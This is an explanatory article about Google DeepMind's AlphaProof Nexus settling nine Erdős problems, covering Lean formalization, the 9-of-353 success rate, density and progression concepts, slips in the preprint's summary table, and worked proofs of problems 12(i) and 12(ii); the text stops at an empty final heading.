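# The nine Erdős problems solved by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus

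## What are the Erdős problems, and which nine did AlphaProof Nexus solve?

The Erdős problems are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), most of them about whole numbers, graphs and sets of points. Erdős wrote around 1,500 papers with about 500 co-authors. For much of his life he had no fixed home and travelled between universities, sharing problems and offering cash prizes for some of them. A typical problem takes a sentence or two to state and little theory to understand, but it may still be hard to solve. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online catalogue of more than 1,200 of these problems, each with a number and a discussion thread where people post solutions and objections. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), answers to Erdős's questions were AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August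 2026.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine problems from the catalogue. The system pairs a large language model with a program that checks proofs, and the team ran it on 353 problems. The nine are problems 12(i), 12(ii), 125, 152, 741(i), 741(ii) and 846, and variants of problems 26 and 138. Five of the answers are yes and four are no.

### From a question in English to a statement in Lean

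A program cannot check a proof of an English sentence. Someone first has to write the question in Lean, a proof assistant: a language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code, and a compiler checks every step. The outcome is a *formal statement*. A toy one looks like this:

```
theorem add_back (a b : ℕ) : (a - b) + b = a := by
  sorry
```

In words, the statement means that for all natural numbers a and b, subtracting b from a and then adding it back gives a. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. Lean accepts it, so the file compiles, but a person or an AI system still has to replace it with a complete proof.

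The toy statement is false, although it looks true. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. For example, 2 − 3 is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. Lean would correctly accept a disproof of the statement as written, but that disproof would not address what the writer meant.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, with no gaps or skipped cases. A person still has to read the statement to judge whether it matches the question Erdős asked, and must also judge whether that question was still open. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), who introduced AlphaProof Nexus in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had experts on the team compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture after every solution. The system also ran a separate checker, which rejects a proof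 if the theorem has changed along the way or an extra axiom has been added.

### Nine out of 353

The formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of unsolved problems written in Lean. In early February 2026 it held 353 statements of Erdős problems. The team attempted all of them with the "full agent", the version of the system that combines the language model with an evolutionary search and an older theorem prover called AlphaProof. The agent proved nine, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and reached its search limit on the other 344 without finding a proof.

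The 344 failures matter because readers who hear only that an AI system solved a famous problem can't tell how many others it tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, makes this case for benchmarks built on open problems, with a list fixed in advance and a result reported for every problem. The DeepMind run comes close to that, since nobody on the team picked promising problems for it.

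Contributors to Formal Conjectures had already done some selecting, though. They choose what to translate, and some questions are much easier to write in Lean than others, a bias that Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge. The collection is not independent of DeepMind either, since five of the paper's authors also co-wrote the paper that describes it. The 2.5% is therefore one system's success rate, in early 2026, on Erdős problems that suit Lean. It is not a reason to expect thirty solutions from the whole catalogue of 1,200.

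The count also refers to formal statements, and one catalogue entry can have several. Problems 12 and 741 each contributed two parts, so the nine results belong to seven entries.

The team first posted most of the solutions in the catalogue's discussion threads. The preprint followed on 21 May 2026, a revised version on 8 June, and the peer-reviewed article in *Science* in October. On 8 October the Science Media Center Germany published comments on the article by three mathematicians, Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), in *KI in der Mathematik*. The summary given there was that AI has clearly progressed but the systems so far could not replace people. A commentary published alongside the article in *Science* was less reserved, concluding that the age of AI in research-level mathematics has arrived, according to 张 (2026), in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, a news story for China's *Science and Technology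 Daily*.

### Sums, densities, progressions and remainders

The nine questions and their proofs need surprisingly few notions, and school arithmetic is enough to follow all of them.

**Sumsets.** The sumset $A+B$ of two sets of numbers contains every sum $a+b$ with $a$ from $A$ and $b$ from $B$. If $A=\{1,2,5\}$ and $B=\{0,10\}$, then $A+B=\{1,2,5,11,12,15\}$. The sumset $A+A$ contains every sum of two numbers from $A$, including each number added to itself, so here $A+A=\{2,3,4,6,7,10\}$.

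A sparse set can still produce every natural number as a sum of two of its members. Take all numbers whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1, together with all numbers whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 2. This set contains only about 2,000 of the first million numbers, but every natural number is a sum of two of its members, because each base-4 digit can be split without carrying (0 = 0+0, 1 = 1+0, 2 = 0+2, 3 = 1+2). For example, 27 is 123 in base 4, and 123 = 101 + 022, or 17 + 10 in decimal. Mathematicians call a set with this property a *basis of order 2*. Problem 741 is largely about what happens to such sums when the set is split.

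**Density.** To say how large an infinite set $A$ of positive integers is, count its members up to $N$, divide by $N$, and let $N$ grow. If the share settles down to a limit, that limit is the *natural density*:

$$d(A)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{|A\cap\{1,\dots,N\}|}{N}.$$

The even numbers have natural density 1/2, and the squares have natural density 0. Only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares, and that share shrinks toward 0 as you count further.

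Some sets have no natural density, such as the set of numbers with an odd number of decimal digits (1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999, and so on).

| Count up to N | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 99 | 9 | 9.1% |
| 999 | 909 | 91.0% |
| 9,999 | 909 | 9.1% |
| 99,999 | 90,909 | 90.9% |

The share oscillates forever. The set's *lower density* is the lim inf of the share, the lowest level that it keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, as $N$ grows. Here it is 1/11. The *upper density* is the lim sup, the highest such level, here 10/11. Both always exist, and when they are equal, their common value is the natural density. Sets like this one, made of finite blocks separated by long gaps, appear in several of the nine proofs.

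Positive lower density is a much stronger property than positive upper density. A set has positive lower density if it contains at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to $N$ for *every* large $N$. Positive upper density only requires this for infinitely many $N$, and the set can be arbitrarily sparse between them.

Two of the nine problems, 125 and 741(i), had this difficulty. The catalogue's wording referred to "density" without specifying which kind, and AlphaProof Nexus first found proofs about natural density, which for 741(i) meant a disproof. A set can fail to have a positive natural density just because the proportion of integers up to n that it contains has no limit as n grows, as with the odd-digit numbers, and that is hardly what Erdős wanted to know. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, the wording was then changed to lower density for 125 and upper density for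 741(i), and the agent settled the corrected questions as well. As with `add_back`, the first proofs contained no mistake that Lean could have caught.

**Arithmetic progressions.** A $k$-term arithmetic progression, or $k$-AP, is a sequence of $k$ equally spaced numbers. For example, 5, 8, 11 is a 3-AP, and 5, 8, 11, 14 is a 4-AP. Three numbers $x<y<z$ form a 3-AP exactly when $x+z=2y$. The set $\{0,1,3,4\}$ contains no 3-AP, but adding 2 creates four: $(0,1,2)$, $(1,2,3)$, $(2,3,4)$ and $(0,2,4)$.

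The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees, for example, that some number leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, remainder 3 on division by 5 and remainder 2 on division by 7. One way to find it is to go through the numbers that leave remainder 2 on division by 3 (2, 5, 8 and so on) until reaching 8, which also leaves remainder 3 on division by 5. Adding 15, a multiple of both 3 and 5, changes neither remainder and gives 23, which leaves remainder 2 on division by 7.

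In general, one can choose the remainders freely as long as the divisors are *pairwise coprime*, meaning that no two share a factor greater than 1. For example, two numbers with the same remainders when divided by 3 and by 5 differ by a multiple of 15. So the fifteen numbers from 0 to 14 all have different pairs of remainders, and since only 3 × 5 = 15 pairs are possible, every pair occurs exactly once. If the divisors are not pairwise coprime, some combinations are impossible, such as remainder 1 when divided by 4 and remainder 0 when divided by 2.

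Adding 105, the product of 3, 5 and 7, to 23 gives another solution, 128, and adding it again gives 233, so solutions can be arbitrarily large. The proofs of 12(i), 12(ii) and the variant of 26 all depend on this fact. It allows a block of numbers to be chosen as large as needed while still controlling the remainders they leave.

### The nine questions and their answers

In the table below, "main" marks a question that belongs to the entry itself, and "variant" marks a related question listed under the same number. The years come from Tsoukalas and colleagues.

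| Problem | Year | Area | Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | Multiples and divisibility | Can an infinite set in which no member divides the sum of two different larger members still have at least a fixed multiple of $\sqrt N$ members up to every large $N$? | Yes | Main |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | Multiples and divisibility | Is there a constant $c>0$ such that every set of the kind in 12(i) has fewer than $N^{1-c}$ members up to $N$, for infinitely many $N$? | No | Main |
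| 26 | 1995 | Multiples and divisibility | If the reciprocals of a set's members add up to infinity, can one always add some $k$ to every member so that the multiples of the new numbers have density as close to 1 as one likes? | No | Variant |
| 125 | 1996 | Additive number theory | Take the numbers with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and those with only 0s and 1s in base 4: does the sumset of the two sets have positive lower density? | No | Main, after the change of wording |
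| 138 | 1981 | Ramsey theory | Let $W(k)$ be the smallest $N$ such that every colouring of 1 to $N$ in two colours contains a $k$-AP in a single colour: does $W(k+1)-W(k)$ grow without limit? | Yes | Variant |
| 152 | 1994 | Additive number theory | If all sums of two members of a finite set are different (a Sidon set), and the set is large, must many of those sums have no other sum right next to them? | Yes | Main |
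| 741(i) | 1994 | Additive number theory | If $A+A$ has positive upper density, can one always split $A$ into two parts whose sumsets with themselves both have positive upper density? | Yes | Main, after the change of wording |
| 741(ii) | 1994 | Additive number theory | Is there a basis of order 2 such that, however one splits it in two, at least one part has a sumset with arbitrarily long gaps? | Yes | Main |
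| 846 | 1992 | Combinatorial geometry | If any $n$ points of an infinite set in the plane include at least a fixed share with no three on a line, is the whole set a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line? | No | Main |

(Ramsey theory is the study of patterns that no colouring or partition can avoid once a structure is large enough.)

The two problems that had been open for 56 years are 12(i) and 12(ii), which Erdős posed with András Sárközy in 1970. The other seven date from 1981 or later. The variant of 26 generalises a question Erdős posed, but he didn't pose the variant himself. Age alone is a poor measure of novelty, because a problem can stay listed as open after the means to solve it have been published, as happened with 846.

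Four of the nine problems are in additive number theory and three are about divisibility. Of the other two, problem 138 is also about arithmetic progressions. Problem 846 is about points in the plane, but its solution turns it into a colouring problem.

### Three slips in the published summary

The preprint summarizes the nine results in a table, but three rows differ from the theorems that the system proved. Two of these rows give statements that are much too easy, and the third gives one that is impossible. The full proofs in the appendix have the correct versions.

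For problem 26, the summary describes a set $A$ for which the upper density of $A+k$ stays below 3/4 for every $k$, where $A+k$ means $A$ with $k$ added to each member. The even numbers satisfy this trivially, because they have density 1/2 and shifting a set does not change its density. The theorem is about the *multiples* of the numbers in $A+k$, and the even numbers do not satisfy that condition. Adding 1 turns them into 3, 5, 7, 9, ..., and every positive integer except the powers of 2 is a multiple of one of those, so the multiples have density 1. The summary also omits the requirement that the reciprocals of $A$ add up to infinity. Without it, a set with one large member would answer even the correct question, since the multiples of a single large number are sparse.

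The conclusion in the row for 741(ii) is reversed. It describes a basis for which both parts of every split have sumsets with bounded gaps. This is impossible, because if one part contains only a single number $a$, its sumset contains only $2a$, with nothing after it. AlphaProof Nexus constructed a basis for which the two sumsets can never both have bounded gaps.

The slip in 12(i) is the subtlest. The summary asks for more than $\delta\sqrt N$ members up to $N$ "infinitely often", for some fixed $\delta>0$, whereas the theorem has a lim inf:

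$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{|A\cap\{1,\dots,N\}|}{\sqrt N}>0.$$

A positive lim inf means that the bound holds for all large $N$. A set can satisfy the bound infinitely often and still have a lim inf of zero. Ignoring divisibility, such a set could have 100 members just below $10^4$, then none until a block of $10^8$ members just below $10^{16}$, then none until a block of $10^{32}$ members just below $10^{64}$, and so on. At the end of each block the count is at least $\sqrt N$, so the bound holds infinitely often. But just before the second block, the set still has only 100 members while $\sqrt N$ is almost $10^8$, a ratio of about one in a million. The ratio is far smaller before the third block and keeps shrinking before each later one, so the lim inf is zero. A set that answers Erdős and Sárközy's question must also satisfy the bound in the gaps, so each block must be large enough to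 last until the next one starts.

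## Which problems had been open for 56 years, and how were they solved?

The 56-year-old problems, 12(i) and 12(ii), both come from a short paper by Erdős and Sárközy (1970), *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers*. It studied infinite sets of positive integers in which no member $a$ divides the sum $b+c$ of two distinct larger members $b$ and $c$. A set containing 5, 6 and 9 fails, because 5 divides 6 + 9 = 15. A set can contain 4, 5 and 6, because although 5 divides 4 + 6 = 10, the condition doesn't apply when one of the numbers being added is smaller than 5.

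Let $A(N)$ be the number of members of $A$ up to $N$. Question (i) is whether some set of this kind has $A(N)\ge\delta\sqrt N$ for a fixed $\delta>0$ and all large $N$. Question (ii) is whether there is a constant $\varepsilon>0$ (called $c$ in the catalogue) such that every set of this kind has $A(N)<N^{1-\varepsilon}$ for infinitely many $N$. The answer to (ii) is no. Erdős and Sárközy had guessed yes, so these sets can be much denser than the two expected.

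### Half of the remainders

Erdős and Sárközy said that a set satisfying the condition has *property P*. The condition is easy to satisfy for finite sets. For example, the set of numbers from 21 to 30 has property P. Two different members add up to at most 59, and three times the smallest member is 63, so for any member $a$, the sum of two larger members falls strictly between $2a$ and $3a$ and can't be a multiple of $a$. For the same reason, the top third of the numbers from 1 to $n$ always has property P.

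Erdős believed that no set does noticeably better than a third. He repeated the question in about ten papers up to 1996, and in the last of them he offered $100 for an answer. Bedert proved him right in *On a problem of Erdős and Sárközy about sequences* (2023): for large $n$, a subset of 1 to $n$ with property P has at most $n/3$ members, rounded up. In the easiest case of the proof, $A$ contains at least about two thirds of the numbers between $2n/3$ and $n$. A theorem on sumsets then guarantees that the sums of those members include a run of more than $4n/9$ consecutive integers. Every number up to $4n/9$ has a multiple in a run that long, so none of them can be in $A$. The smallest member $s$ is therefore above $4n/9$. The numbers between $s$ and $2s$ pair off so that each pair adds up to $3s$, and $A$ can contain only one number from each pair. Counting the members that remain possible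 gives at most $n/3$. The other cases, where $A$ has fewer members near the top, take up most of the 43-page paper.

Infinite sets are much more constrained, because each member restricts all later members. Suppose 7 is in the set. The nonzero remainders on division by 7 form the pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. If one later member leaves remainder 2 and another leaves remainder 5, their sum is a multiple of 7, which is forbidden. So the later members can use at most one remainder from each pair, and at most one of them can be a multiple of 7.

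Erdős and Sárközy built on this to prove that every infinite set with property P has density 0. If the upper density were positive, they could find $k$ members that become pairwise coprime after division by a common factor. Each of the $k$ numbers rules out about half of the remainders for later members with the same common factor. These restrictions are independent by the Chinese Remainder Theorem, so together they leave only about $1/2^k$ of the possible remainders. For large $k$, this contradicts the assumed positive upper density.

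They also showed that for any function $f$ that tends to infinity, however slowly, some set with property P has more than $N/f(N)$ members up to $N$ for infinitely many $N$. Density 0 is therefore the best upper bound that holds for all large $N$. To build such a set, choose starting points $y_1<y_2<\dots$ that grow very fast, and let block $i$ contain every number between $y_i$ and $\tfrac32y_i$ that leaves remainder 1 on division by $(2y_{i-1})!$, the product of all whole numbers up to $2y_{i-1}$. Every member of an earlier block divides that product, so members of later blocks leave remainder 1 when divided by it. The sum of two such later members leaves remainder 2, and no member of the set divides 2, so the earlier member does not divide the sum.

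The factorial makes the gaps enormous. If one block lies between 10 and 15, the next members must leave remainder 1 when divided by 20!, which is about $2.4\times10^{18}$, so no member can lie between 15 and that number. When $N$ reaches that number, $\sqrt N$ is more than a billion, but the set still has at most 14 members. Problem 12 is about what happens in these gaps.

### Just short of the square root

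Erdős and Sárközy used the squares of the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 as an example that gives a lower bound valid at every $N$. The first five of these primes are 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23, with squares 9, 49, 121, 361 and 529. If such a prime $p$ divides a sum of two squares $x^2+y^2$, it must divide both $x$ and $y$. For $p=7$, this is because nonzero squares leave remainders 1, 2 and 4 when divided by 7, and no two of these, even the same one twice, add up to a multiple of 7. So $7^2$ cannot divide the sum of the squares of two other primes.

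This set has about $\sqrt N/\log N$ members up to $N$. For $N = 10^{12}$, it has about 39,000 members, while $\sqrt N$ is a million, and the ratio of the count to $\sqrt N$ keeps falling as $N$ grows. Erdős repeatedly asked for a denser set. In particular, he asked whether the $n$th member could be smaller than $n^2$, which would put the count above $\sqrt N$.

Elsholtz and Planitzer (2016), in *On Erdős and Sárközy's sequences with Property P*, came close. They replaced single primes with products of $i$ different primes, all of the same type as before, and took the squares of those products. For any fixed $i$ this set also has property P. If one of the squares divides the sum of two others, then every prime in the first product must appear in the other two products as well, and since all three have exactly $i$ primes they are the same number. But a fixed $i$ gains only a little, because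 the number of such primes in a typical integer slowly increases with its size. They therefore took the union over all $i$. To keep the layers from interfering, they multiplied everything in layer $i$ by the fourth power of a prime reserved for that layer. This gave

$$A(N)\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{\sqrt N}{\sqrt{\log N}\,(\log\log N)^2(\log\log\log N)^2}$$

for some constant $\kappa>0$ and all large $N$. Most of the logarithm in the 1970 bound has become its square root, but the ratio to $\sqrt N$ still tends to 0. Question (i) remained open.

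On question (ii), mathematicians had made progress only for sets whose members are pairwise coprime. Tomasz Schoen proved in 2001 that such sets satisfy $A(N)<2N^{2/3}$ for infinitely many $N$. Baier's *A note on P-sets* (2004) lowered this bound to $(3+\varepsilon)N^{2/3}/\log N$ for any $\varepsilon>0$, also for infinitely many $N$. Both proofs used the large sieve, a tool that bounds the size of a set from the remainders it avoids. It suits this problem because each member rules out at least half of the remainders for all later ones. The squares of primes are also pairwise coprime, so the best possible exponent for such sets lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

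Both results hold for infinitely many $N$, but Elsholtz and Planitzer omit that qualification when they summarise them. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12*, the documentation page for the Lean statements of the problem, also omits it and gives both as bounds for all large $N$. Both bounds are false in that form. The primes in the 1970 block construction are a counterexample if the starting points grow fast enough. They are pairwise coprime, they keep property P because removing members never destroys it, and near the end of a block they far outnumber $N^{2/3}$. The proofs of (i) and (ii) do not use these two Lean statements, which are listed under problem 12 as background results.

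Schoen's theorem restricts the possible counterexamples to (ii). For example, if the number of members of a set up to $N$ always stays above $N^{0.9}$, the members cannot be pairwise coprime. In the sets that AlphaProof Nexus found, all the members of a block are multiples of the same prime.

### The agent's proof of (i)

The agent's set is again a union of blocks, placed far apart, but it has a much cheaper way to separate them than the factorial. Block 1 gets the prime 3, block 2 gets 5, block 3 gets 7, and so on through the odd primes. Write $F_i$ for the prime that belongs to block $i$. Every member of block $i$ is a multiple of $F_i$ and leaves remainder 1 on division by each of the earlier primes. The Chinese Remainder Theorem turns these conditions into a single one:

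| Block | Divided by 3 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 | Divided by 11 | Single condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any | any | any | remainder 0 on division by 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | any | any | remainder 10 on division by 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | any | remainder 91 on division by 105 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | remainder 946 on division by 1,155 |

The modulus in the last column is $V_i=F_1F_2\cdots F_i$. It grows quickly, but it is tiny compared with the factorials of 1970.

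Now suppose that $a$ is in block $i$ and divides $b+c$, where $b$ and $c$ are larger members and at least one of them, say $b$, is in a later block. Since $a$ is a multiple of $F_i$, so is $b+c$. But $b$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $F_i$, and $c$ leaves remainder 0 (if it is in block $i$) or 1 (if it is in a later block). The sum therefore leaves remainder 1 or 2, which is a contradiction because $F_i$ is at least 3. The agent started with 3 because, on division by 2, a remainder of 2 would be the same as 0.

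That leaves the case where all three numbers are in the same block. The agent made each block narrow, with every member between the starting point $P_i$ and $1.1P_i$. The sum $b+c$ is then between $2P_i$ and $2.2P_i$, so the only multiple of $a$ it can equal is $2a$. Then $b$, $a$ and $c$ would form a 3-AP, so the agent chose blocks that contain no 3-APs.

For a progression-free pattern, the agent wrote numbers in base 2 and read the digits in base 3. For example, 5 is 101 in base 2, and 101 in base 3 is 10. Calling this function $f$, the values for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10. They contain no 3-AP, and the digits explain why. Twice a value of $f$ has only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3. When two values of $f$ are added, there is no carrying, and a digit 1 appears wherever they differ. So the sum of two values can be twice a third only if all three are equal. The members of block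 $i$ are the numbers

$$P_i+V_i\,f(y),\qquad y=0,1,\dots,X_i-1,$$

where $P_i$ has the right remainder for block $i$ and $X_i$ is the number of members. Adding multiples of $V_i$ leaves the remainders unchanged.

To make the set dense enough, each block must contain enough members to keep $A(N)$ near $\sqrt N$ until the next block starts, so the agent set $X_i$ equal to $\sqrt{P_{i+1}}$, rounded down. These members also have to fit into a narrow block. Reading binary digits in base 3 sends the $2^k$ numbers below $2^k$ to values below $3^k$, so a block with $2^k$ members needs a width of about $V_i3^k$ and starts at about ten times that. The block has enough members until $\sqrt N$ reaches $2^k$, at $N=4^k$. Since $4^k$ is far larger than $3^k$, there is room for the next block to start after this one ends and before $4^k$.

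The agent took $k=(i+20)^3$ and $P_i$ slightly above $10V_i3^k$. The proof requires $P_{i+1}\le4^k$, which mainly depends on $3^{(i+21)^3}$ being smaller than $4^{(i+20)^3}$. This is true for large $i$ because the ratio of consecutive cubes approaches 1, but it fails for small cubes. With $k=i^3$, for example, the second block would involve $3^8=6{,}561$ and the first only $4^1=4$. The shift by 20 skips the small cubes, so the inequality holds from the first block on.

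It remains to count. If $N$ lies in the gap after block $i$, the set has at least $X_i$ members up to $N$, and $X_i$ is essentially $\sqrt{P_{i+1}}$, which is at least $\sqrt N$. If $N$ lies inside block $i$, one can ignore that block and count only the previous one, which has about $\sqrt{P_i}$ members. Inside the block, $N$ is less than $2P_i$, so $\sqrt{P_i}$ is more than $\sqrt{N/2}$. Hence

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{A(N)}{\sqrt N}\ \ge\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\approx0.71,$$

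and the answer to (i) is yes. The 2 is generous. Because the blocks are narrow, $N$ is in fact less than $1.1P_i$ there, and the same count gives about 0.95.

### Question (ii) and Behrend's spheres

The base-3 pattern is too sparse to settle (ii). It contains $2^k$ of the numbers below $3^k$, so it has at most about $x^{0.63}$ members up to $x$ (the exponent is $\log2/\log3$). To stay above $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ for small $\varepsilon$, the agent needed progression-free sets with an exponent close to 1. It got them from a construction Felix Behrend published in 1946.

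Behrend used the geometry of a sphere. If two different points lie on a sphere, the point halfway between them lies strictly inside it, so no three different points on a sphere are equally spaced along a line. He turned points into numbers by treating their coordinates as digits, in a base large enough that adding two points never causes a carry. If three different numbers satisfied $b+c=2a$, their points would satisfy the same equation, which is impossible for three different points on a sphere.

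In two dimensions the sphere is a circle. The points (1, 7), (5, 5) and (7, 1) all lie on the circle $x^2+y^2=50$. Reading each pair of coordinates as digits in base 15 gives the numbers 22, 80 and 106. Adding (1, 7) and (7, 1) gives (8, 8), while doubling (5, 5) gives (10, 10), so 22 + 106 = 128 is different from 2 × 80 = 160.

Three points on a circle are not many, and the construction becomes efficient only in high dimensions. Allow each coordinate to be any whole number from 1 to $m$, and take $d$ coordinates. There are $m^d$ points. The squared distance from the origin is a whole number no larger than $dm^2$, so all the points lie on at most $dm^2$ spheres, and one of the spheres must contain at least $m^d/(dm^2)$ of them. With digits up to $m$, base $2m+1$ is enough to avoid carrying, so the corresponding numbers are below $(2m+1)^d$. Dividing by $dm^2$ hardly matters when $d$ is large.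 The exponent is therefore close to

$$\frac{\log m}{\log(2m+1)},$$

which is about 0.76 for $m=10$ and 0.91 for $m=1{,}000$. It gets as close to 1 as one likes when $m$ increases, but never reaches it.

The rest of the proof resembles that of (i). The agent put the same large digit in front of all the numbers in a pattern, which makes the blocks narrow enough that $b+c$ is always less than $3a$. It marked the blocks with odd primes as before and let the dimension in block $k$ be about $(k+10)^4$. Because of the gap between blocks, block $k$ must have at least $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ members even when $N$ has reached block $k+1$. The agent chose $m$ so large that $m>(2m+1)^{1-\varepsilon/2}$. Written as powers of $2m+1$, the number of members then has exponent at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)k^4$ and $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ has exponent $(1-\varepsilon)k^4$, both up to terms of order $k^3$. The product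 of the marker primes adds only a term of order $k^2$, so the first exponent is larger once $k$ is large.

The choice of $m$ depends on $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $m$ has to be more than $2^{19}$, about 524,000, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger $m$ and so a different set. This is enough for question (ii), because a negative answer means that no single $\varepsilon$ works for all sets, and showing that takes only one set that breaks the bound for each $\varepsilon$. But Tsoukalas and colleagues state a stronger theorem above the proof, that one set satisfies $A(N)\ge N^{1-\varepsilon}$ for *every* $\varepsilon>0$ and all large $N$. The set in their proof does not do this, because once $m is fixed, the exponent in the gaps cannot rise above $\log m/\log(2m+1)$. The theorem is still true, as a simpler set shows.

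### The progression-free sets are unnecessary

In both proofs, the agent used progression-free sets to exclude $b+c=2a$ within a block, but this condition was unnecessary. Both $b$ and $c$ are larger than $a$, so their sum is larger than $2a$. In a narrow block the sum is also smaller than $3a$, so it cannot be a multiple of $a$. The same argument shows that the numbers from 21 to 30 form a valid set.

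This only works if the Lean statement really requires $b$ and $c$ to exceed $a$. It does: the description of the definition on Google DeepMind's documentation page forbids different members $a$, $b$, $c$ with $a\mid b+c$, $b>a$ and $c>a$. The theorem in the preprint has the same condition. (Bedert and Baier also forbid the case $b=c$, which the Lean statement allows. For problem 12 the difference is harmless, since $2b$ also lies strictly between $2a$ and $3a$ within a narrow block, and the argument with remainders works for $b=c$ too.)

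Progression-free sets would matter if $a$ could lie between $b$ and $c$. Erdős and Sárközy began with that version, in which no member may divide the sum of any two others. They changed the condition to "two larger" members because they observed that, for finite sets, the original version more or less reduces to the old problem of how large a set without 3-APs can be. The agent's argument for a single block would be the right one for the original version.

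The superfluous steps don't make the agent's proofs wrong, but they do change how one should describe the achievement. Tsoukalas and colleagues present the proof of 12(i) as an example of combining distinct mathematical arguments, namely the Chinese Remainder Theorem and the properties of progression-free sets. Of these, the proof needs only the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because the digits in base 3 and Behrend's spheres only remove members that could have stayed.

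### One set that answers both questions

Without the progression-free sets, each block can simply contain every number with the right remainder. A small example shows how this goes. Let the first block consist of the multiples of 3 from 30 to 33, which are just 30 and 33. Let the second consist of the numbers from 1,000 to 1,100 that are multiples of 5 and leave remainder 1 on division by 3:

$$\{30,\,33\}\quad\text{and}\quad\{1000,\,1015,\,1030,\,1045,\,1060,\,1075,\,1090\}.$$

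Neither 30 nor 33 divides the sum of two larger members. Both are multiples of 3, so any sum that either divides must be one too. Every number in the second block leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. Adding 33 to one of them therefore gives a sum with remainder 1, such as 33 + 1000 = 1033, and adding two of them gives a sum with remainder 2, such as 1000 + 1015 = 2015.

Within the second block, take $a=1000$. The sums of two larger members range from 1015 + 1030 = 2045 to 1075 + 1090 = 2165, and none is a multiple of 1000. For the other members $a$, the sums of two larger members also lie strictly between $2a$ and $3a$. The number 1015 does divide 1000 + 1030 = 2030, but this is allowed because 1000 is smaller than 1015. The whole block is an arithmetic progression, which the agent took care to avoid. With the agent's base-3 pattern, only 1000, 1015, 1045 and 1060 would remain.

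For the infinite set, let $P_i=2^{i^3}$, and let block $i$ contain every number between $P_i$ and $1.1P_i$ that is a multiple of $F_i$ and leaves remainder 1 when divided by each earlier odd prime. The set $A$ is the union of all the blocks. The two arguments used on the example show that $A$ has property P.

The count is short too. The numbers with the right remainder are $V_i$ apart, and the block is $P_i/10$ wide, so it has about $P_i/(10V_i)$ members. The $i$th odd prime is at most $2^{i+1}$, by Bertrand's postulate (there is always a prime between a number and its double). Multiplying these bounds gives $V_i\le2^{2i^2}$. For large $i$, block $i$ therefore has at least

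$$2^{\,i^3-2i^2-5}$$

members. They have to last until the end of the next block, where $N$ is at most $1.1\cdot2^{(i+1)^3}$, which is less than $2^{\,i^3+3i^2+3i+2}$. Both exponents are $i^3$ plus terms of order $i^2$, so their ratio tends to 1. It follows that for every $\varepsilon>0$, $A(N)\ge N^{1-\varepsilon}$ for all sufficiently large $N$. One set does this for every $\varepsilon$ at once, as the theorem in the preprint asserts.

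The convergence is slow, and the set looks poor in the first few blocks. The table shows the set just before the next block starts. The last column gives the exponent $t$ for which the set has $N^t$ members.

| Last complete block | Its members | Next block starts at | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (265 and 280) | $1.3\times10^8$ | 0.04 |
| 3 | about 128,000 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 0.27 |
| 4 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | $4.3\times10^{37}$ | 0.40 |
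| 5 | $2.8\times10^{32}$ | $1.1\times10^{65}$ | 0.50 |
| 6 | $4.1\times10^{58}$ | $1.8\times10^{103}$ | 0.57 |
| 10 | $1.1\times10^{289}$ | $4.7\times10^{400}$ | 0.72 |
| 100 | about $2^{999{,}259}$ | $2^{1{,}030{,}301}$ | 0.97 |

The first block is empty because no multiple of 3 lies between 2 and 2.2. Up to about $10^{65}$, the set falls short in its gaps of what question (i) requires, so nobody would have found it by computing the first few million members of candidate sets and comparing the counts.

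The growth rate of the starting points $2^{i^3}$ is a compromise. If they grew much more slowly, say as $2^i$, the modulus $V_i$ would soon be larger than the blocks, leaving the blocks empty. If they grew much faster, say as $2^{2^i}$, each block would start near the square of the previous starting point, and the exponent in the gaps could not exceed about 1/2. With $2^{i^3}$, the ratio of successive exponents, $(i+1)^3/i^3$, approaches 1, and $V_i$ becomes negligible because its exponent is only of order $i^2$.

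The same set answers question (i) more strongly than Erdős and Sárközy asked. With $\varepsilon=1/4$, $A(N)$ is at least $N^{3/4}$ for all large $N$, so $A(N)/\sqrt N$ is at least $N^{1/4}$ and tends to infinity. Erdős later wanted a set whose $n$th member is below $n^2$, and this set satisfies that for all large $n$.

The tally of nine counts (i) and (ii) separately, although Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that the answer to (ii) implies the answer to (i). They included both proofs because Formal Conjectures lists the questions as separate theorems and the agent solved each independently. The agent found several proofs of (ii), and the team wrote up the first, which also differed most from the proof of (i).

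### Back to the 1970 construction

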